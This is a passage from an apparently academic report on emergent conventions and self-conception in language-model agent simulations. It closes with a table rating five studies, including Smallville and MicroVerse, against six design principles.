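The reply is convincing about the bias. Knowledge of coordination games might explain why agents try to match, which their prompt rewards anyway, but it doesn't explain why M beats Q. The bias is emergent in the strong sense, because it depends on histories that agents create for one another. Its direction still comes from the model, which reacts unequally to equivalent histories. A solitary agent given the same histories in writing would presumably react the same way.

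A shared convention is not a self-conception, however. These agents had no names or personalities, and the researchers didn't ask them to describe themselves. An agent can use M in every round without any text about who it is. The convention isn't a role either, since it makes all the agents alike. The same process could plausibly settle whether agents in a village say "farmer" or "grower", and so affect the words they use to describe themselves. But it wouldn't determine which agent is the farmer, or whether calling itself a farmer changes what that agent does.

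### The principles applied to five studies

The table below is this report's own assessment, not part of the audit. It estimates the Unawareness verdicts from each study's design, without showing the prompts to six models. A study can meet a principle and still lack a needed comparison. None of the six principles requires a run without partners, and MicroVerse, the desert world of Ng and colleagues, meets three of them but lacks a run without assigned personas.

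| Principle | Smallville | Project Sid's role experiment | Takata and colleagues (2024) | MicroVerse | Alisch and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | Met | Not met, on purpose | Not met, on purpose | Met | Met |
| Interaction | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Memory | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Minimal-Control | Partly met: the software requests traits and an occupation | Not met: the goal prompt favors lasting goals | Mostly met: no task or goal | Partly met: reflection shows the old and current profiles together | Mostly met: no task or assigned goal |
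| Unawareness | Probably met | Uncertain | Probably met until the personality test | Doubtful: the prompt hints at a change of identity | Probably met: the tests used copies outside the world |
| Realism | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met: one comparison with human contact data |
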